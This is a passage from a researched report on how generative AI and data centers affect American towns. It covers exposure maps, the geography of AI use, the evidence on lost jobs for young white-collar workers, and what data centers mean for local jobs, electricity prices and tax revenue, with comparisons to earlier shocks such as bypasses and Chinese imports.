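| Factories, building and transport | 10% | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The office town's score is 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 48 percent. The same calculation gives 26 percent for the factory town.

Some researchers instead measure exposure as the share of workers for whom AI could affect at least half of their tasks. That share is 50 percent in the office town and 15 percent in the factory town, so the gap grows from 22 points to 35, although the occupations and their scores are the same. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts* (2025) describes its local figures as shares of this kind. But its method note describes multiplying each occupation's average rating by local employment, which would normally give an average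 score. It is therefore safer to compare places within one map than percentages from different maps.

The formula for AI exposure resembles the one for exposure to Chinese imports, but it relies only on a judgment about what the technology could do, whereas the import measure used goods that had arrived.

### What the score leaves out

An employer has to buy AI software, connect it to existing systems and reorganize work around it. A bank with 5,000 clerks can spread that cost over many jobs, while a dentist with one receptionist may not bother, even if the clerks and the receptionist have the same exposure score.

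The score also does not distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one. When AI does half of a job, the effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI lets web designers finish a site in half the time, and prices fall. Employment among designers rises by 25 percent if customers order 2.5 times as many sites, but falls by 40 percent if they order only 1.2 times as many.

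The effect of a job loss on a town also depends on where the customers are, which an exposure map doesn't show. An insurance clerk whose company sells policies across the country does traded work, so losing that job reduces the money coming into town. If a dentist replaces a receptionist with software, patients still pay the local dentist, who may spend the savings nearby.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Brookings used ratings of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could affect. Current systems can do much longer pieces of work, so the old ratings probably understate exposure in some occupations.

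### How the forecast turned over

In 2019, Brookings forecast that automation would hit small industrial metro areas such as Kokomo, Indiana, hardest. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *AI and American Dynamism*, the study estimated AI's impact on 800 occupations through 2030 from the effects of computers and automation between 1980 and 2016. Routine physical and mental tasks, which were common in small towns and rural areas, looked most vulnerable.

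The forecast had begun to change before ChatGPT existed. The earlier forecast had grouped AI with robots and ordinary software. Later in 2019, *What jobs are affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019) used new scores by the economist Michael Webb that covered AI alone. The occupations AI seemed likely to affect were very different from those that robots and ordinary software had affected.

Generative AI made the difference much clearer because it can draft reports, analyze data, create images and write programs, but it cannot weld a frame or lift a patient. Brookings concluded in 2025 that the geography of AI exposure looked like the opposite of the earlier pattern. By 2026, Digital Planet was projecting that Kokomo would have some of the lowest job losses of any metro area and Silicon Valley the highest of any major one.

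Kokomo moved from one end of the list to the other mainly because forecasters changed their minds about what the technology would do. Neither forecast has come true yet. The old one could still be partly right if robots become cheap and capable enough for more hands-on work, so a town planning for the next twenty years should not rely on its current rank.

### The most and least exposed places

According to the 2025 Brookings map, generative AI could change at least half the tasks done by 43 percent of workers in San Jose, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. Exposure was also high in San Francisco, New York, Washington and Durham, North Carolina, but low in Toledo, Ohio, and Fort Wayne, Indiana.

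AI exposure can vary nearly as much within a state as across the country. In California, it ranges from 42.8 percent in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, to 26.7 percent in Mono County, in the mountains. It varies less among counties in North Dakota and Mississippi, which have no large office-based metro areas.

Brookings puts average exposure at 35 percent in the 821 most urban counties and 30 percent in the 1,053 rural ones. Rural exposure is nearly as high because schools, clinics and government offices employ people there too.

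To make its map, Indeed Hiring Lab rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how far generative AI could take them over. It then calculated the share of each sector's skills that AI could do alone or largely handle with people checking its work. For each of 386 metro areas, it weighted the sectors by their share of local job advertisements over the year to May 2026.

| Most exposed metro areas | Score | Least exposed metro areas | Score |
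|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose, California | 59 | Homosassa Springs, Florida | About 40 |
| Seattle, Washington | 57 | Gettysburg, Pennsylvania | About 40 |
| Washington, D.C. | 54 | Gadsden, Alabama | About 41 |
| San Francisco, California | 53 | Kankakee, Illinois | About 41 |
| Austin, Texas | 52 | Williamsport, Pennsylvania | About 41 |

The average score is 44. Only ten metro areas scored about 49 or more, and the other 376 scored between roughly 40 and 49. The main difference is therefore between a few centers of software and professional work and everywhere else, and small differences in rank among ordinary metro areas mean little.

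Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of a local economy, because sectors where workers leave often, such as restaurants, account for a larger share of advertisements than of jobs. And if Seattle employers stopped advertising for programmers because of AI, the city's exposure score would fall, even though its existing programmers would be as exposed as before.

The two maps show the same broad pattern even though they use different ratings. This is better evidence than agreement among studies that all use the OpenAI scores, because those studies would share any mistake in the scores. The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found high exposure in the city's technology and finance districts and low exposure in the old industrial districts on its edge.

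Exposure is even more concentrated in large cities when researchers count exposed jobs instead of comparing their share of local employment. San Jose has a higher share than New York, but New York is much larger and has many more exposed workers. A town's prospects depend more on the share, since that determines how many other jobs remain to support local shops.

The exposed places also differ politically from many of the factory areas that earlier automation hit. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* (June 2026) compared counties' exposure with their votes. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024. Brookings attributes this to "occupational sorting", since Democratic areas tend to be urban and have more office work.

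### Where people use AI

Exposure changes someone's work only if people use the technology. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of working-age people in each county who actively use AI. It used Microsoft's anonymized records of computer use, which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other services as well as Microsoft's own.

An estimated 32.9 percent of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, 21.8 percent in counties with smaller cities and 16.2 percent in rural ones. Use is about twice as high in metropolitan counties as in rural ones, while Brookings' exposure rate was only about a sixth higher. If both estimates are right, rural workers use AI less than their jobs' exposure would suggest.

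The rural figures are less reliable than the urban ones. Many small counties have too few Microsoft users for a direct estimate, so the model also uses data on neighboring counties, the state, residents' ages and how urban the county is. For Harding County, New Mexico, with 635 people, the estimate comes almost entirely from those sources. Misra and colleagues also adjusted each county's figure for access to computers and the internet, which may widen the gap between rural and urban counties.

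As a check, they removed each state in turn and predicted its larger counties from the rest of the country. The predictions differed from the main estimates by an average of 2 percentage points. The estimates are therefore consistent, but their accuracy can't be confirmed because no independent survey of AI use covers every county.

AI use is especially high in college towns. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age people, 13 of the 15 with the highest use were in the top 5 percent for their share of residents aged 18 to 24. Some of this use must be students doing coursework, so high use there does not show that local employers have reorganized their offices.

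Among the largest metro areas, Washington had the highest AI use, and use was also high in Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta. Most older industrial areas had lower use. Counties with more jobs in finance, information, professional services and health care had higher use, even after adjusting for age, income and how urban they were. The health care result is surprising because Indeed Hiring Lab counts health care among the sectors that AI is furthest from transforming. Hospital offices may use AI for records and billing while nurses' hands-on work changes little.

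Local AI use is also a poor guide to local job losses because a company can use AI in one place and cut jobs in another. For example, if an insurance company in Dallas installs AI that answers customers' calls and then closes its call center in a small Oklahoma town, the town loses jobs because of AI use measured in Dallas.

### Smaller places with a lot of exposed work

Some small metro areas rank high because of one large employer. Lexington Park, Maryland, scored about 50 on Indeed's map, level with Los Angeles, because it has a naval air station that tests new military technology. Huntsville, Alabama, a center of aerospace research, scored about 49. Both depend heavily on federal spending, which may affect their jobs more than AI does.

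University towns and state capitals are another exception. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who would struggle to find another job. It scores each occupation's adaptive capacity based on its workers' savings and ages, how easily their skills transfer to growing occupations, and the population density of the places where they work.

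Of 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software developers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million were in occupations that ranked in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Of these workers, 86 percent were women, and most were clerks, secretaries and receptionists.

These more vulnerable workers make up between 2.4 and 6.9 percent of employment in American metro areas. The share is high in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Mark Muro, one of the researchers, explains in Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) that universities and state governments do a lot of administrative work. He adds that the largest numbers of vulnerable workers are still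 in big metro areas.

Even 6.9 percent is modest compared with factory towns' dependence on manufacturing. In a metro area with 20,000 jobs, it equals 1,380 workers. If AI eliminated a third of those jobs over ten years, the area would lose about 46 jobs a year, not counting second-order effects. But a state capital's clerks are partly like workers in traded industries, because taxpayers across the state pay their wages, so losing those jobs would reduce the town's income from outside.

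The adaptive capacity scores may overstate how well graduates would adapt to losing their jobs. Manning and colleagues point out that the scores are based on studies of isolated layoffs, in which a worker could look for a similar job elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for many related occupations at once, a lawyer's transferable skills would be less help in finding another job. Each occupation also gets a single score, so a 56-year-old who has spent a career at one small company is rated the same as a 30-year-old in San Francisco with the same job title.

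Call-center and back-office towns are harder to find on these maps because a metro area usually includes many other employers. Suppose a call center employs 600 people in a town with 3,000 jobs, within a metro area with 60,000 jobs. If call-center jobs have an exposure score of 80 percent and other jobs average 40 percent, the call center raises the town's average exposure by 8 percentage points but the metro area's by only 0.4. County-level studies of interstates could miss a bypassed town for the same reason.

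The Brookings analysis identifies customer service as routine work that generative AI puts at risk. In a town with a call center serving distant customers, this work would be highly exposed to AI and would bring in outside income, which the town could lose quickly if one employer closed its center. To find such towns, researchers would need occupation data for individual towns or ZIP codes, or records of the largest employers.

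Factory towns also have some exposed jobs. Digital Planet expects the manufacturing jobs most at risk from AI to be relatively well-paid office jobs, not production-line jobs. A plant could keep all its machine operators and still move much of its accounting, purchasing and design work to software.

### Job losses in national data

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed payroll records from ADP, a large payroll company, and compared people aged 22 to 25 in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI with those the same age in the other 60%.

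Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the others. If each group had started with 1,000 workers, the exposed group would have ended with 890 and the other with 1,100. The exposed group is therefore about 19 percent smaller than it would be if it had grown as fast as the other. Of the 210 jobs that separate the two groups in this example, 110 were lost and 100 were never added.

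The study's November 2025 version reported a 16 percent relative fall, adjusted for changes in hiring at each firm. After improvements to the data, such estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method. The 2026 revision emphasizes the simpler comparison, in which the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The earlier 16 percent is a different measure, so it can't be compared directly with the 19 percent.

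The revision reports no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Base pay has changed little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons to suspect AI. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where people use AI more as an assistant. Young workers also fared worse in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models can reproduce easily.

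But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began to diverge before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from the data alone how much of the gap AI caused.

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), covers workers of all ages. It compares the number of white-collar jobs with the number the country would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The actual number is about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the projected number of about 33.4 million. The report attributes the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs.

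White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for a little under half of the shortfall. The rest is growth that the trend predicted but that did not happen, so the total is very sensitive to the trend. If other factors slowed white-collar job growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, they would explain the whole shortfall. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

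Other national studies mostly show that any effect on employment is narrow so far. Atkinson and Yamco's *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and infers only a slight effect on total unemployment. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* reports that the national share of workers in exposed occupations had barely moved by February 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a large AI effect on white-collar jobs, although the two counts define the affected jobs differently.

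People's chances of finding or changing jobs can shift even when the number of jobs is stable. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that highly exposed workers in jobs where employers had adopted AI became less likely, relative to other groups, to find a job or switch to a new one. These workers also changed activities within their existing jobs more often, much as German workers did at firms that adopted robots.

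The clearest losses may be among freelancers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews studies of online freelance markets, which generally found that AI reduced demand or earnings for tasks such as writing and translation. These freelancers can live anywhere, so their losses are unlikely to show up as the decline of any one town.

### What regional data can show so far

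None of these national results shows where the missing jobs would have been. The ADP study compares occupations, not places, so its 19 percent gap may not hold in San Jose or Seattle, despite their high exposure. Young programmers in Seattle may have done better or worse than those elsewhere.

Much less of the evidence is broken down by place. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that job postings are somewhat lower in metro areas highly exposed to AI. AI could explain this, but many of these areas also depend on technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Without a comparison that accounts for those cutbacks, the figure is only weak evidence about AI's effect on hiring.

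A 2026 Census Bureau study by Tucker comes closer to a regional test because it compares combinations of industry and state, such as finance in Ohio or construction in Texas. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in the more exposed combinations immediately after ChatGPT's release, but after adjustment, some of the decline may have begun earlier. Much of the difference in exposure is between industries rather than between states, so the result does not show that more exposed states lost more jobs.

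*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) links exposure scores to new unemployment insurance claims, which can be broken down by region. Such a tracker could quickly reveal a large layoff at a call center or an insurance office. It would mostly miss the pattern in the national data, because graduates who never find a first job usually lack the work history needed to claim.

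Even a real regional difference would be hard to detect while the losses fall mainly on young workers. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of the jobs in each of the two invented towns, or 800 jobs. Half of these are in exposed occupations in the office town, compared with 15 percent in the factory town. A 19 percent shortfall in the exposed jobs would leave the office town with 76 fewer jobs and the factory town with 23 fewer. The closure of one supermarket could easily mask that difference of 53 jobs out of 10,000.

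People who miss out on jobs because of AI may also live far from where those jobs would have been. A graduate from Kokomo who would once have moved to San Jose for a first programming job may now stay in Kokomo and work in a shop. County statistics would show San Jose with one job fewer than it would have had and Kokomo with one more resident, even though the person who became worse off grew up in Kokomo. Researchers could measure this only with records that follow people from where they grew up, like those that revealed the gains from rural interstates.

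## Data centers and the places that host them

AI models run in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. Many rural counties gained jobs and earnings from an interstate, and some local officials hope a data center will bring similar gains. But drivers who leave an interstate buy fuel and meals nearby, while people use a data center over the internet without visiting the town.

A data center does traded work, but very little of its income becomes local pay. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) estimates that a large campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion and needs only 50 to 200 people to run it. If a campus hired 100 people and each job supported another half a job nearby, the town would gain 150 jobs. That is a fifth of the 750 jobs that the town in the earlier example lost after its employer cut 500.

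### Cheap land and skilled workers

According to Hicks, about 70 percent of American data centers process data for users outside the local area, and these centers account for an even larger share of the floor space. Their developers want water, cheap land and cheap local government, and the buildings need almost no workers. The other 30 percent are smaller and close to skilled workers in fields such as finance, medical diagnosis and national security, who need powerful computers nearby. Hicks's column gives no source for this split, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

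In a later column, Hicks (2026) gives Loudoun County, Virginia, as an example of the skilled-worker type. It has more than 300 data centers and 443,000 residents, about 60 percent of whom have college degrees. Developers build there even though land typically costs over $500,000 an acre. A rural county cannot become another Loudoun by hosting a data center, because distance from the computers doesn't matter for most uses of AI. A software company can use a data center in rural Oregon without moving there.

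### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes far more people than running it. Meta is building one of the world's largest in Richland Parish, Louisiana, a community of about 20,000 people. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* projects 7,500 construction jobs but only 1,000 permanent ones, or more than $50 million of investment per permanent job.

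Forecasts often overstate the gain. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the usual models add up the jobs at the site, at its suppliers and in the shops where these workers spend their pay. The models don't subtract jobs lost at other employers. If a data center hires 100 technicians and 60 of them leave local employers who can't replace them, the county gains only 40 jobs. Construction workers may also come from other building sites nearby.

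In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks tested whether data centers brought net job gains to the 254 counties of Texas, using difference-in-differences on quarterly data from 2000 to 2024. Each opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential building. He found no significant gain in the information sector, which includes data centers, and his estimate of 153 added data-processing jobs was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

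Hicks's results can't establish his conclusion that data centers create no net jobs. A gain of 150 permanent jobs would be very hard to detect in the total employment of a large Texas county. Hicks also could not use his main method on total employment, because it was already growing at different rates in the counties that later got data centers and those that didn't.

### National estimates

National studies show better results for jobs, though less so in rural areas. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compared counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and about 3.5 percent in the longer term, while wages rose by 1.1 percent and 5 percent over the same periods.

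Nearly all of this gain was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent. The effect on jobs and wages elsewhere was negligible, although Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports a small fall in rural unemployment rates. Yue and Zeng explain that a city already has the contractors, suppliers and engineers that a data center needs, while a rural county has to bring in many of them. Interstates likewise brought little or no gain to remote counties without a sizable city.

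But developers may also choose cities that are about to grow, so Bahar and Wright revised their study to compare places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it, much as Wiltshire used counties that blocked Walmart. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes the revised results, which cover about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects. Employment in data processing rose 56 percent over the first decade. Together with gains in telecommunications, that implies roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose 2 to 5 percent.

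An earlier draft estimated that the median host county gained about 4,400 private-sector jobs, with wages up by 3 percent. The two job figures are not directly comparable, because the newer one seems to cover only the industries closest to data centers. But the draft also estimated 500 extra jobs in the information sector alone, so the estimates depend on which places the researchers use for comparison. Canceled sites are also an imperfect comparison, since a developer may cancel a project because the local economy is weakening.

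*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, May 2026 version) instead uses two instruments to predict data center growth: a county's distance to long-distance fiber-optic lines and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. When the paper compares counties only by whether they ever had a data center, it estimates that hosting one raised employment by nearly a fifth between 1995 and 2020 and house prices by 77 percent of their 1995 level. These estimates are too large to believe. Big, educated cities prospered after 1995 for many reasons, so using the second instrument probably means that some growth from other causes is counted as an effect of data centers.

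A revised version replaces these instruments with one based on where the terrain made fiber routes cheap to build and where data centers could connect to them. Alvarez and colleagues report that the new instrument does not predict how counties were doing before the data center boom, and they still find gains in jobs and wages. Data centers therefore probably help the average host county, but a rural host can more realistically expect one or two hundred permanent jobs than growth of several percent.

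### Electricity prices

Yue and Zeng found that electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened, in places where the local utility covered a small enough area to measure the effect. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 instead lowered the average household's electricity rates by 6 percent.

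Both results are possible because power companies have large fixed costs, such as power lines, and spread them over all the electricity they sell. The table shows an invented power company before and after a data center increases the company's electricity sales by half.

| | Before | After, with spare capacity | After, with a new power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sold (kilowatt-hours) | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
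| Fixed costs per year | $80 million | $80 million | $140 million |
| Running costs per year | $50 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| Average price per kilowatt-hour | 13.0 cents | 10.3 cents | 14.3 cents |

Watten and colleagues used each state's highway length in the 1947 interstate plan as their instrument for data center growth. Researchers had used the same plan to study rural highways. Planned highway length predicts data center growth only weakly, and states with more planned highway may differ in other ways that affect power prices. Watten and Blanford work for the power industry's research institute. They warn that future limits on supply could reverse their result.

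Data centers may already be raising electricity costs. Brookings reports that power supply costs in a grid region serving 65 million people rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026) forecasts that even a modest boom could raise retail electricity prices substantially.

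Hicks argues that a county's electricity bills will rise whether or not it hosts a data center, because utilities spread the cost of new infrastructure across the whole state. The May version of the Alvarez study is consistent with this, since data centers' effect on electricity prices disappeared when the study compared counties within the same state. If Hicks is right, a town that refuses a data center gives up the tax revenue but still helps pay for the power lines.

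### Morrow County, Oregon

Amazon began building data centers in Morrow County and neighboring Umatilla County about 15 years ago, and the two counties now have more than 50. In 2023, Morrow County had four large Amazon data centers and several hundred local jobs tied to them, according to Fortune (2023). Local officials then approved tax breaks worth about $1 billion for five more, hoping to attract $12 billion of investment.

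The county assessor's figures for 2025 appear in *Administration of Data Center Valuation and Property Tax Incentives* (2026), a presentation by OSATCA, Oregon's association of tax assessors and collectors.

| Morrow County, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of all taxed property | $4.20 billion |
| Value of exempt data center property | $7.25 billion |
| Property tax charged | $72.3 million |
| Property tax waived on data centers | $123.6 million |
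| Data center payments in place of that tax | $23.9 million |

The payments equal a third of all the property tax charged in the county, a large gain for local services, but only 19 percent of the tax that the data centers would otherwise have owed. The remaining $99.7 million in uncollected tax comes to about $100,000 a year for each job, even if the data centers now support 1,000 jobs.

The county lost that money only if Amazon would have come without the tax breaks. Blue Mountain Eagle's *Amazon seeks tax breaks for 5 new data centers* reports that low taxes were the main attraction and that officials feared losing the company to Umatilla County or Washington state. But Brookings reports that large cloud and AI companies choose sites mainly for power, land and fiber, and that incentives equal only about 2 percent of construction investment in the counties that host them. Both could be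 true if companies choose a region for its power and land, then choose between neighboring counties based on taxes. In that case the counties would do better to agree on a tax rate than to compete.

The exemptions last 3 to 15 years. Once they end, the data centers become taxable, but by then the original equipment has lost much of its value. The assessors also report that companies often then file valuation appeals, which can be expensive for a county to fight.

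Industrial electricity use at the local cooperative had also grown quickly, and was 266 percent higher than in 2016 by the time Amazon asked for the 2023 tax breaks. Some of what Amazon pays for electricity returns to customers. The City of Hermiston's *Greater Hermiston Enterprise Zone* estimates that Amazon will pay the city, which is in Umatilla County, $1.7 million in electricity fees in 2026–27, enough to cut residents' bills by 3 percent.

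Local opinion is divided. David Sykes, who chairs the county commission, says in the Hermiston Herald's *Eastern Oregon leaders praise data centers, look to future* that schools and the health district have more to spend. Jim Doherty, a former commissioner, worries that the data centers' water use will worsen nitrate pollution in the groundwater. He also objects to the tax breaks and the diesel backup generators, according to Sierra (2026) in *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*.

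### Tax revenue without many jobs

The best argument for hosting a data center is the tax revenue, which can fill the gap in a town's budget after a large employer leaves, even if the data center hires few of the people who lost their jobs. At the low multiplier, the example town lost $2.9 million a year in revenue. Data centers in Morrow County pay about eight times that, even with the exemptions.

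In Richland Parish, sales tax collections reached $38 million in the first quarter of 2026, six times as much as a year earlier, according to KEDM (2026). The school superintendent, quoted by Meta (2026), says teachers' yearly bonuses rose from $10,000 to more than $50,000. But much of this revenue comes from construction. Moneywise reports that Meta's sales tax payments will probably fall sharply once the data center is finished, and that the company will then get an 80 percent cut in its property tax. A parish that used the money for permanent salaries could soon face a shortfall, so one-time spending on roads or school buildings is safer.

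Loudoun County has a more lasting source of revenue because it taxes the computers themselves. A taxpayer group found that data centers provided 38 percent of the county's revenue in 2025, according to The Center Square's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*. The county has cut its property taxes as a result. But this reliance on one industry would leave it badly exposed if companies moved their computers elsewhere or needed fewer of them.

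The main argument against hosting a data center is that a community may accept noise, water use and the loss of land for revenue that its government has already given up through tax breaks. A state evaluation in Georgia estimated that only about 30 percent of data center activity depended on the state's tax exemption. If so, most of the tax break went to companies that would have built there anyway.

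### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. They passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

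The successful measures included 5 complete bans, 12 partial bans and 3 six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were on non-binding questions, and about half of all the measures were in Ohio. A vote is more likely where residents are already angry about a project, so these places are not a random sample. But opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted. Watten and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly 70 percent of Americans opposed having a data center near them.

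Local bans will probably move more data centers than they prevent. Most data centers serve distant users, so a developer turned away by one town can look for land and power in another county, though the minority that must be near skilled workers have fewer alternatives. Places that already host data centers may therefore get more. Oregon's governor called for a statewide moratorium in September 2026, but officials in Morrow County expected projects on private land there to continue.

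Developers may find fewer places willing to host data centers as state politicians respond to the same voters. The governor of Texas, who once promoted the state as a center of AI development, now wants to restrict data centers in rural communities and end tax incentives for data centers, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). A J.P. Morgan strategist quoted by Cameron expects longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays.

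The remaining sites are likely to be in places that need the revenue most, including towns that have lost an earlier employer. In Jay, Maine, developers plan to turn a closed paper mill into a $550 million data center, and in 2026 the governor vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have stopped the project. If many other towns refuse, places like Jay should be able to ask for more tax revenue and smaller exemptions than Morrow County got.

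## What the cases share and what they imply for AI

AI could take away a town's customers, as a bypass or a Walmart did, or replace the work that brings money into the town, as Chinese imports did. Past losses of these kinds differed in size, how long they lasted and who bore them.

| Case | What the place lost | Who gained, and where | Speed | Measured size | How long it lasted | Did the original residents lose? |
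|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Passing customers | Businesses further along the road | Immediate | Retail sales 22% lower in Texas at the average traffic split; no clear effect on total jobs in Kansas | Two or three years for travel businesses in Kansas | Some owners did; no study followed residents |
| Interstate, for the county next door | Mainly shoppers | The county with the highway | Over two decades | Earnings 1–3% lower | At least 24 years | Unknown, though people born in highway counties gained |
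| British railway closures | Access to jobs and markets | London and other large cities | Three decades | Population 3% lower per 10% of access lost | Until at least 2001 | Unknown |
| Walmart Supercenter | Shoppers, and orders for local producers | Walmart, its distant suppliers and many shoppers | One to five years | Total jobs 2–3% lower | Poverty still higher after ten years | Poor and jobless residents probably did |
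| Chinese imports | Factory work | Factories in China, and shoppers everywhere | About two decades | Employment rate 0.8 points lower per $1,000 of imports per worker | Until at least 2019 | Many factory workers never fully recovered their earnings |
| Robots in the United States | Factory tasks | Buyers of cheaper goods, mostly elsewhere | Over a decade | Employment rate 0.39 points lower per robot per thousand workers | Not established | Not established |

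The effects are measured in different units, so their sizes do not show which shock was worst. Comparing hard-hit places with lightly hit ones is more useful. The British parishes that lost the most rail access ended up with 24 percent fewer people than those that lost the least, a gap that grew by about 0.9 percent a year. Employment rates in American areas at the 75th and 25th percentiles of import exposure diverged by only about 0.8 percentage points. Yet the import studies found lasting harm to particular workers, while nobody knows whether the people who left British villages were worse off. Forecasting which towns will shrink therefore does not identify where people will suffer most.

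The distance to the new jobs also mattered. A motel cleaner could drive to a job at the new exit, but a furniture worker could not commute to a factory in China. AI is more like imports in this respect, because the companies that sell it employ few people near the offices that use it.

### Two ways AI could affect a town's office work

Suppose two towns each have 20,000 residents and 60 accountants who do the residents' taxes. One of the towns also has 240 accountants who keep the books for companies around the country.

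| | Town with local accounting only | Town that also has traded accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants at the start | 60 | 300 |
| Jobs lost if AI replaces a third of the traded work | 0 | 80 |
| Jobs lost if residents take a third of their business to a distant AI service | 20 | 20 |

When AI replaces accounting work that a town sells to clients elsewhere, the town is like a factory town that lost its orders to China. A local accountant whose customers start buying tax returns from a distant AI service is more like the furniture shop after the road improved.

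Losing traded work also costs the town more per job than losing local work. Suppose a tax return costs $300 from the local accountant and $60 from an AI service. The accountant loses $300 whenever a client switches. If the client is a resident, they save $240, so the town loses $60 overall. If the client lives in another state, the savings go elsewhere and the town loses the full $300. A lost traded job would therefore cost the town five times as much as a lost local one, assuming that the whole fee had been local income and the accountant finds no other work.

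The loss of traded work would fall mainly on software and finance centers, call-center towns, state capitals and university towns.

The loss of local customers would be spread much more evenly, because people everywhere need tax returns, wills and medical advice. Services that consist mostly of documents or conversation would be the most vulnerable. An AI service can explain blood test results remotely, but someone nearby still has to draw the blood. Some small towns would gain more than they lost, because a town without a lawyer has no legal practice to lose and its residents would no longer have to drive elsewhere for legal help.

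The best place to tell these effects apart is a town with almost no traded office work. If its accountants keep their jobs while those in bookkeeping centers lose theirs, AI is mainly replacing traded work. If its accountants lose jobs too, either residents are buying elsewhere or the local practices are using AI themselves and need fewer staff. The number of clients at local practices would show which. Paid preparers in the United States must sign the tax returns they complete, so the tax authority could calculate the share of a town's returns completed by local preparers. A fall in that share would mean that residents had switched to a distant supplier or to software they use themselves.

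### The forecast that knowledge cities lose first

Digital Planet projects that AI will eliminate 9.3 million American jobs over two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how quickly employers adopt it. It projects the highest losses as a share of local jobs in places such as San Jose, Washington and Durham. The university towns of Boulder, Ithaca, Madison and Ann Arbor are also among the 25 cities at highest risk. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, where Digital Planet is based, told Fortune (2026) that knowledge centers face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing and over five times the income loss.

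The effects of earlier office technology support the idea that expensive cities lose jobs first. A study of technology spending at more than 200,000 American workplaces, summarized by the American Economic Association, found that firms in expensive cities spent more on information technology per worker, and that jobs for bookkeepers, administrative assistants and data entry clerks declined substantially faster there. Higher pay is a likely reason. If software that does a bookkeeper's work costs $50,000 a year everywhere, it saves money where a bookkeeper costs $65,000 but not where one costs $45,000.

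But a city that loses these jobs first will not necessarily decline. Autor, Dorn and Hanson report in their early draft that overall employment did not fall in areas with many routine jobs that office computers could take over. Digital Planet excludes new jobs from its index, so it projects gross losses, not changes in a city's total employment. It projects a loss of 11.3 percent in the District of Columbia, the highest of any state or district. A city where employment would otherwise grow by 1.5 percent a year would add nearly 8 percent in five years, offsetting most of a loss that size.

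The forecast also depends on a recent change of opinion. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) described Ithaca as relatively well insulated from automation, but it is now on Digital Planet's high-risk list.

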